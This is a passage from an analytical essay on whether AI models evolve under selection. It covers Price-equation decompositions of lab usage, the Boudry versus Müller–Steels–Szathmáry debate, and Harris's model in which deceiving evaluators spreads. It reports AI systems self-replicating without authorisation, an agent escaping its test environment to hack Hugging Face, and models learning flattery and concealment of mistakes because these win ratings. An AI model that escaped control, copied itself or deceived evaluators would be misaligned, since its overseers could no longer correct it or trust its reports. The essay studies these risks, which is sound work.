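| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner sells office software | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Test score | 80 | 70 | 60 | 50 |
| Derivatives | 90 | 90 | 10 | 10 |

Across all four models, each extra point on the test goes with 3.2 more derivatives. Within each company, the better model has no more derivatives than the worse one, so the software probably explains the whole difference. If the derivatives keep their parents' scores, their average is 73, compared with 65 for the parents. This rise is counted as selection in the Price equation's first term, although the score did not cause it. This matters for prediction because the average would fall if the software company later released worse models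 than its rival.

Two comparisons could separate these causes. People could rate the same answers with and without the models' names, which would measure the effect of brand. When several companies serve the same open-weight model, any difference in use between them must come from something other than the model, such as price, speed or marketing. Usage can also understate how much people prefer a model when chips are scarce, because a lab that has to ration its best model may lose customers who wanted to use it more.

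Biologists separate the effects of heredity and upbringing by giving young animals to foster parents, and open-weight models allow a similar test. Suppose ten unconnected companies each fine-tune both Model X and Model Y and offer the results to their own customers at the same price. If customers use the versions of X more at nearly all ten, the owners' advantages cannot explain the difference, so something in X's weights must have helped.

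### Change within labs and shifts between them

When the average capability of the models people use rises, labs may have improved their models or people may have moved to better labs. Let sᵢ be lab i's share of use and zᵢ its model's score. The change in the average is

Σ sᵢΔzᵢ + Σ Δsᵢzᵢ + Σ ΔsᵢΔzᵢ

The first sum measures the change in the labs' own scores, weighted by their old shares. The second measures the effect of users shifting between labs, with each lab's score held at its old value. The third, the interaction, is positive when the labs that gain users also improve the most. An example with three invented labs illustrates the calculation.

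| | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C | All labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of use, before and after | 0.50, 0.55 | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.20, 0.15 | 1, 1 |
| Score, before and after | 60, 75 | 50, 66 | 40, 58 | 53, 69.75 |
| Within labs | 7.5 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 15.9 |
| Between labs | 3.0 | 0 | −2.0 | 1.0 |
| Interaction | 0.75 | 0 | −0.90 | −0.15 |

The average rises by 16.75 points, and shifts between labs account for only 1 point of that, or 6%. The interaction is slightly negative because Lab C improved most while losing users. If each new model counts as the descendant of its lab's old one, the between-lab sum is the selection term of the Price equation, and the other two sums together are the transmission term.

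New labs need a separate term. If a new lab with a score of 80 took 10% of use, its entry would add 0.1 × (80 − 53) = 2.7 points to the average, more than the shift between established labs did. A lab that closes also raises the average if its score was below average.

The short lags between labs limit how much shifts in use can contribute to capability. Suppose all labs improve at the same rate, and in one year a tenth of use moves from labs four months behind the frontier to the leader. The average user gains 0.4 months of progress from the shift and 12 months from the labs' own improvements, so the shift accounts for about 3% of the total gain. If half of use moved, from labs seven months behind, the shift would account for about 23%.

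The result could differ greatly for traits that labs are not all trying to change in the same direction. Suppose the three labs' models refuse 40%, 60% and 80% of risky requests, and none of these rates changes. With the same shift in shares as before, average refusal falls from 54% to 52%, entirely because of movement between labs.

To apply this to real labs, researchers would need shares of use on two dates, measured in the same unit, and scores from the same test. Weekly users, subscriptions and tokens can't be compared directly, since one programming agent may process as many tokens as a large group of people chatting. Counts of derivatives, such as Qwen's, share a unit, but they measure what developers build on, which may differ from what most people use.

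### How weakly markets select between ordinary firms

Economists have made such calculations for many industries, and they often find that efficient firms take little market share from inefficient ones. Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues, in *Corporate performances and market selection*, studied French manufacturers from 1989 to 2004 and Italian ones from 1991 to 2004, all with at least 20 employees. They compared firms within narrow industries, so that most would be real competitors. More productive firms were persistently more profitable, but neither productivity nor profitability predicted sales growth well.

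Bottazzi and colleagues also review studies that split productivity growth into parts. In Canada, shifts between existing plants made a small or moderate contribution after 1979. In Britain the contribution was negative, meaning that less productive businesses gained share. These results depend on the method, because some economists split the interaction term between the other two. This would lower the between-lab part from 1.0 to 0.925 in the three-lab example, but in real data it can change the sign.

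Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection, and corporate growth*, found that market selection was also weak in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. Improvement inside firms contributed more to productivity growth than shifts in market share between firms. A firm's growth depended more on recent changes in its relative efficiency than on the level of that efficiency. Selection had more effect on small and medium-sized firms than on large ones.

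Entry and exit may account for more of the selection. Economists including Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan treat them as a separate source of productivity growth. According to Bottazzi and colleagues' review, about half of new firms close within five years, but some survivors grow and contribute significantly. Anthropic and DeepSeek are young companies, so counting only shifts between older labs would leave out an important part of the change in AI.

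Selection could be stronger between AI labs than between factories, because a software developer can sometimes switch models by editing a few lines of code. But long contracts, scarce chips, bundled products and the large size of most frontier labs weaken it. The evidence from manufacturing makes it unsafe to assume that the lab with the best model will grow fastest.

### The case that AI is domesticated

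Even where some models leave more descendants than others, people choose which to copy, retrain and retire. Boudry and Friederich argue that this matters more for predicting AI's character than whether Lewontin's conditions hold. They call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates. AI models are domesticated, because developers decide which to build and release.

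Hendrycks expects selfish AI because evolution tends to produce selfish animals. Boudry and Friederich reply that this tendency belongs to blind selection, where nobody chooses the criteria. Breeders can select against selfishness. They have often killed aggressive dogs or prevented them from breeding, which meets all of Lewontin's conditions and produces docile animals. Boudry and Friederich do not assume that domesticated AI would be safe, since people have also bred dogs to fight and an army could breed AI systems to kill.

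Hendrycks argues that competition limits what developers can select. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation and nuclear power grew safer under competition because customers or regulators demanded it. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 revealed serious security failures at the airline Pan Am, costly legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI is harder to regulate than a nuclear reactor, because it has many more uses and engineers understand its workings less well.

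The aviation example also depends on customers noticing the harm. A crash is obvious, but a user may still give a high rating to a chatbot that flattered them into a bad decision. Darwin described "unconscious selection", in which people change a breed just by keeping the animals they like best. If users and developers keep the models they like best, they could breed flattery into them without meaning to. Human control of reproduction rules out blind selection, but it does not guarantee that people get the traits they would choose on reflection.

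### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a warning about "evolvable AI" in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Their abstract distinguishes breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and human control weakens. They write that in ecosystems, selfish replication reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even among very simple programs.

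Their example of an ecosystem is Tierra, a simulation in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. It produced parasites, and then parasites of those parasites, although nobody had selected for them. They also think some current techniques are moving toward such an ecosystem. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests the result. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, objects that people chose the two coding tests that largely determine which agents reproduce. He is right that this is still breeding, because people set the tests and the agents do not spread by themselves.

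A stronger argument concerns the traits that breeders select for. A cow that gives more milk is no harder to control, but Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect breeders to select AI for cognitive capacity, "closing the very gap that enables human control". Boudry answers that chess programs have far surpassed people without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, while an agent that writes code and operates computers has many more ways to get round a restriction. Boudry is right that greater ability need not bring any wish to escape, but it does make an agent harder to control if its task or a mistake leads it to try.

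The two sides also disagree about open-weight models. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think that selection by so many independent users looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry compares these users to the thousands of farmers and dog owners who created the traditional breeds, and suggests that their varied tastes make it less likely that all AI will become selfish. This variety is a good reason to doubt that one type will take over, but it is less reassuring about rare dangerous variants, because no single breeder can withdraw a model that others have already downloaded.

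According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the April paper recommends that AI reproduction stay under centralised human control, which "needs to be absolute and complete". This would be difficult to apply because developers of open-weight models give up that control when they publish the weights.

### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry published a shorter version of these objections as a commentary in the same journal in July. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer that even careful breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, and behavioural tests can miss rare disasters. Simple statistics support them. If a model passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 (at 95% confidence). At that rate, a billion similar requests would produce 300,000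 failures.

Boudry replies in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders judged dogs by their behaviour for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. But a dangerous dog is one animal, whereas every copy of a model has the same weakness. Breeders also had many generations to notice a problem before a breed became common, while a lab can put a new model into worldwide use on the day it is released.

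Müller and colleagues also argue that the ecosystem scenario is closer than Boudry thinks. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and others where models exploited security flaws to copy themselves onto other machines without authorisation. They acknowledge that this copying is not yet a result of evolution. Exact copies do not vary, so selection would also require inherited changes that affect how well the copies survive.

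A reader of Boudry's second essay raised another case, in which an agent system running on OpenAI models broke out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Such an incident is strong evidence that AI systems do more than wait for instructions. It is weaker evidence of evolution, because the system would have to leave a lasting line of varied copies, and an intrusion can succeed without doing that.

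Both sides expect that any AI reproducing in the wild would be hard to eradicate. An imperfect defence removes the copies it can detect and leaves the rest to multiply, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and security software, with tame AI helping to hunt feral AI. Another reader noted that feral dogs still behave much like pets, because they inherit traits that people bred into their ancestors. Escaped AI models should also resemble their source models at first, but how long this lasted would depend on how fast they changed and which traits helped them survive.

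Boudry disagrees with Müller and colleagues less about policy than about timing. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty is no reason to delay cost-effective action against serious harm. Boudry objects that the principle doesn't account for what people lose by giving up a useful technology. He blames it for air pollution deaths that nuclear power could have prevented, and for stunted growth and blindness that Golden Rice, a crop enriched with vitamin A, could have prevented. But he supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents.

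Measuring the average number of new copies that each copy makes before someone removes it would settle the question of timing. Epidemiologists already use this measure. If the average is 0.8, one escaped agent leads to an average of five copies, including itself, before the line dies out. If it is 1.2, the number of copies grows about sixfold in ten generations. Researchers would also have to check whether the surviving copies differ from those that defenders removed, and whether the survivors' own copies inherit the difference.

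Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, ask for measurable limits of this sort. They point out that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeder and ecosystem until they can tell when a system has passed from one to the other. They propose assessing the whole system around a model, since a harmless model could become part of a self-copying system if someone gave it the right tools.

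### Whether a model has a stake in its survival

Eric Drexler, a writer on advanced technology, raises a more basic objection in *The Resource Frame* (2026). Every animal's ancestors all survived long enough to reproduce, so its abilities evolved to serve survival and reproduction. AI development instead selects parameters that reduce training error, and architectures, datasets and training procedures that produce useful systems. Neither criterion rewards a system for preserving itself.

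It can also be unclear what counts as the survivor. One AI product may start dozens of specialised models for a single task and shut them down afterwards. Many copies of a system can share what they learn through a common update, so the knowledge lasts even though no individual copy does. Drexler concludes that AI can be highly capable without any built-in drive to persist, though it may learn to imitate one from human writing.

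He does expect selection to have effects, and compares it to breeding domestic animals. He mainly fears that AI will become very good at pleasing people in ways that damage their judgment and independence, as social media did by maximising engagement. This is close to the argument about flattery, and it does not require a model to want anything.

Boudry uses Drexler's point to deny that today's models deceive in the biological sense. A moth with misleading wing patterns has no intentions either, but its genes become more common when the patterns fool predators. Boudry argues that once a model is in use, its future spread does not depend on whether it deceives anyone.

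That is true of a single conversation if no one learns from it, but it is doubtful for a series of models. Labs rely partly on evaluators' judgments and users' ratings to decide which versions to release and develop. If a version earns better ratings by concealing its mistakes, and its successors inherit the habit, concealment becomes more common because it worked. By the same test Boudry applies to the moth, this would be deception under selection. Drexler is right that nothing here implies a general drive to survive, but selection can favour a particular trait without such a drive.

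### A model of AIs that design their successors

Harris provides the clearest mathematical version of this problem in his model of programs that design their own successors. A program's fitness is the amount of computing that people allocate to its descendants. Let yₘ(t) be the amount of program m in generation t, fₘ its fitness, and Qₙₘ the probability that a successor it designs is program n. Then

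yₙ(t + 1) = Σ Qₙₘ fₘ yₘ(t)

People control f, because they can refuse to run a successor, but not Q, because they do not choose what the parent designs. Possible programs form an endlessly branching tree, in which no line returns to an earlier design. This tree suits large redesigns better than a model based on biology's small, roughly reversible mutations does.

Fitness need not rise under these assumptions. If every program can design only one successor, people have no alternatives to choose between, and each successor may be worse than the last. A program's own fitness can also be a poor guide to how its line will grow. Suppose Program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while Program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After one generation, A's line has 3 units and B's has 1. After three generations, A's has 3 and B's has 4,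 and after ten, A's has 3 and B's has 512. Harris calls a line's long-run growth factor per generation its lineage exponent, which here is 1 for A and 2 for B.

If fitness has an upper limit, a rule that Harris calls locking guarantees that fitness approaches the highest level any line can reach. Under this rule, every program has at least a fixed chance, η, of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness as its parent and designs only copies of itself.

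Suppose a program with a fitness of 2 produces 10% locked copies, while its other successors and all their descendants have a fitness of 1. The locked copies make up 10% of the population after one generation, 64% after five and 98% after ten. A weaker rule, which gives each program only a 10% chance of designing a successor at least as fit as itself, does not have this effect. The line with a fitness of 2 could then shrink by four fifths each generation, because each program in it would leave an average of only 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 successors with that fitness.

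Labs can make something like a locked copy by storing a model's weights. In Harris's model, a locked copy's fitness never changes, but a stored AI model's fitness can fall, because customers who are happy with it today may ignore it once better ones appear. The guarantee also applies to fitness rather than benefit to people. The expected outcome could be terrible even if the average program were excellent, because a single bad program might be able to cause a catastrophe.

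Harris then divides fitness into a part from real capability and a part from deceiving evaluators. He assumes that the two add together and that successors inherit them independently. Under locking and bounded fitness, evolution pushes both to their maximum. If capability contributes 10 and deception 3, a deceptive program has a fitness of 13 and an equally capable honest one has 10. If the two groups started with equal numbers, honest programs would make up only 7% of the total after ten generations.

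In Harris's model, people always decide which programs reproduce, so the programs are domesticated in Boudry and Friederich's sense, but deception still spreads. Boudry and Friederich's best reply is that real developers would notice the deception and select against it. Harris leaves this out, since the people in his model don't change their criteria in response to what the programs do. Boudry thinks deception currently lowers an AI model's fitness, because labs retrain models when they find it.

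Which of them is right depends on how often evaluators catch deception. Suppose deception adds 3 to fitness when undetected and subtracts 10 when caught. It then raises fitness on average if the chance of detection is below 3/13, or about 23%. A stricter penalty lowers this threshold, but it also increases the reward for deception that evaluators cannot detect.

Harris suggests judging programs by automatically scored objective tasks instead of by human opinion. Misleading a human evaluator would then not improve a program's score, although the program could still score well without doing the task properly. Automatic scoring is practical for mathematics and much of programming, but less so for tone, honesty or the handling of risky requests, which a computer often cannot check. A lab that selected only on objective tasks would leave those traits to chance or to whatever happened to accompany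 a high score.

A lab could test Harris's central assumption on its own past decisions. New investigators would re-examine the candidate versions of a model that the lab once compared, looking for misleading answers that the original evaluators missed. If the versions the lab kept had misled evaluators more often than equally capable ones it dropped, the lab would have been selecting for deception without knowing it.
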